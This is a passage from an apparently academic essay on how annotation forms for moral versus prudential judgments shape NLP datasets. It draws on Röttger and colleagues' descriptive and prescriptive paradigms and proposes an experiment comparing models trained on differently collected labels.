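No list of answer options is neutral between Mill and his critics on whether conduct that affects only oneself can be immoral. Liga and colleagues told their annotators to classify a matter as moral or prudential according to whose interest is at stake. This is a sensible way to get clean examples for an experiment, but it settles the dispute in advance. An annotator who agreed with Kant that it is wrong to waste one's talents would have had to label doing so prudential. High agreement under such a rule is therefore weak evidence that people would draw the line there themselves.

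The two-stage form lets annotators label the same act both "morally wrong" and "imprudent", but it still slightly favours liberal views. Asking whether others may interfere can remind annotators of liberty while they are deciding. The form also lacks an option for faults of character, such as intemperance, that Aristotle would have wanted to include. Adding one would suit perfectionists, but it would suggest to everyone else that personal choices, such as what to eat for dinner, reflect on a person's character.

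In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) offer a way to be open about such choices. They distinguish descriptive annotation, which surveys what annotators believe, from prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one belief set out in a guide. They argue that most dataset designers have followed neither approach, so their data represent neither a range of opinion nor a consistent view.

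In their experiment, three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group asked whether they personally found each post hateful had low agreement (0.20 on Fleiss's kappa). The group given a detailed guide reached 0.78, while the group given only a short definition of hate speech reached 0.15. If the same holds for moral labels, adding "personal choice" with a one-line definition will not be enough to make annotators use it consistently.

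A descriptive version of the two-stage form would ask annotators what they personally think, and the designers would publish every answer instead of choosing a single label. Users of the fast-food item would see that nine of 100 annotators thought it wrong. The drawback is that a representative sample of opinion requires dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, as Röttger and colleagues point out.

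In a prescriptive version, annotators following a liberal guide might tick "morally wrong" only if an act breaches an obligation to somebody else. Under a perfectionist guide, they might also tick it for acts that waste a major talent for no good reason. Either guide could produce high agreement, but this would show only that annotators had understood the guide, not that it was right. The guide would be public, though, so critics could object to a particular sentence instead of guessing what thousands of workers had meant by "bad". Designers who can afford it could have the same items labelled under both guides. Where the labels differed, the verdict would depend on moral theory.

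### An experiment on trained models

Better labels do not necessarily produce a better model. Researchers could test whether they do by randomly assigning annotators to the two-option form, the single list or the two-stage form, giving all three groups the same items, and training a copy of the same model on each group's labels. They could start with the 400 rules for which Forbes and colleagues collected ratings from 50 people each, and which Galarnyk and colleagues later reused, but they would need to add more items about self-regarding conduct.

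The test items should have reference answers from people who used none of the three forms and explained their judgements in their own words. Otherwise each model would have an advantage on the form that produced its training data. Two error rates matter most:

- *F* is the share of acts that the reference group considers self-regarding and not wrong, but that the model calls wrong.
- *M* is the share of acts that the reference group considers wrong, but that the model does not call wrong.

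A model that answered "personal choice" to everything, including theft, would have the best possible *F*, 0, but the worst possible *M*, 1. The new options therefore improve the model if *F* falls and *M* does not rise. Because the longer form takes more time, researchers should compare the models both on equal numbers of items and on equal annotation budgets.

Two further comparisons would help explain any improvement. In the first, researchers would train a model on the two-stage labels with the extra answers shuffled between items, to test whether the information in those answers matters or just the longer format. In the second, they would put the two-stage questions in a model's prompt without any new training. The models that Liga and colleagues studied could already name the standard at stake for most phrases, so asking better questions might work as well as collecting better labels.

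The test should also include pairs of items that differ only in who bears the consequences. Liga and colleagues wrote 35 such pairs, including one about driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt" or "your own seatbelt". Only 23 passed their check by language models, so researchers would need more pairs and human checks. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes acceptable answers from answers given for the right reasons. A model might learn only that burgers go with "personal choice", and would then give the same answer for a father who buys his burgers with his daughter's lunch money.
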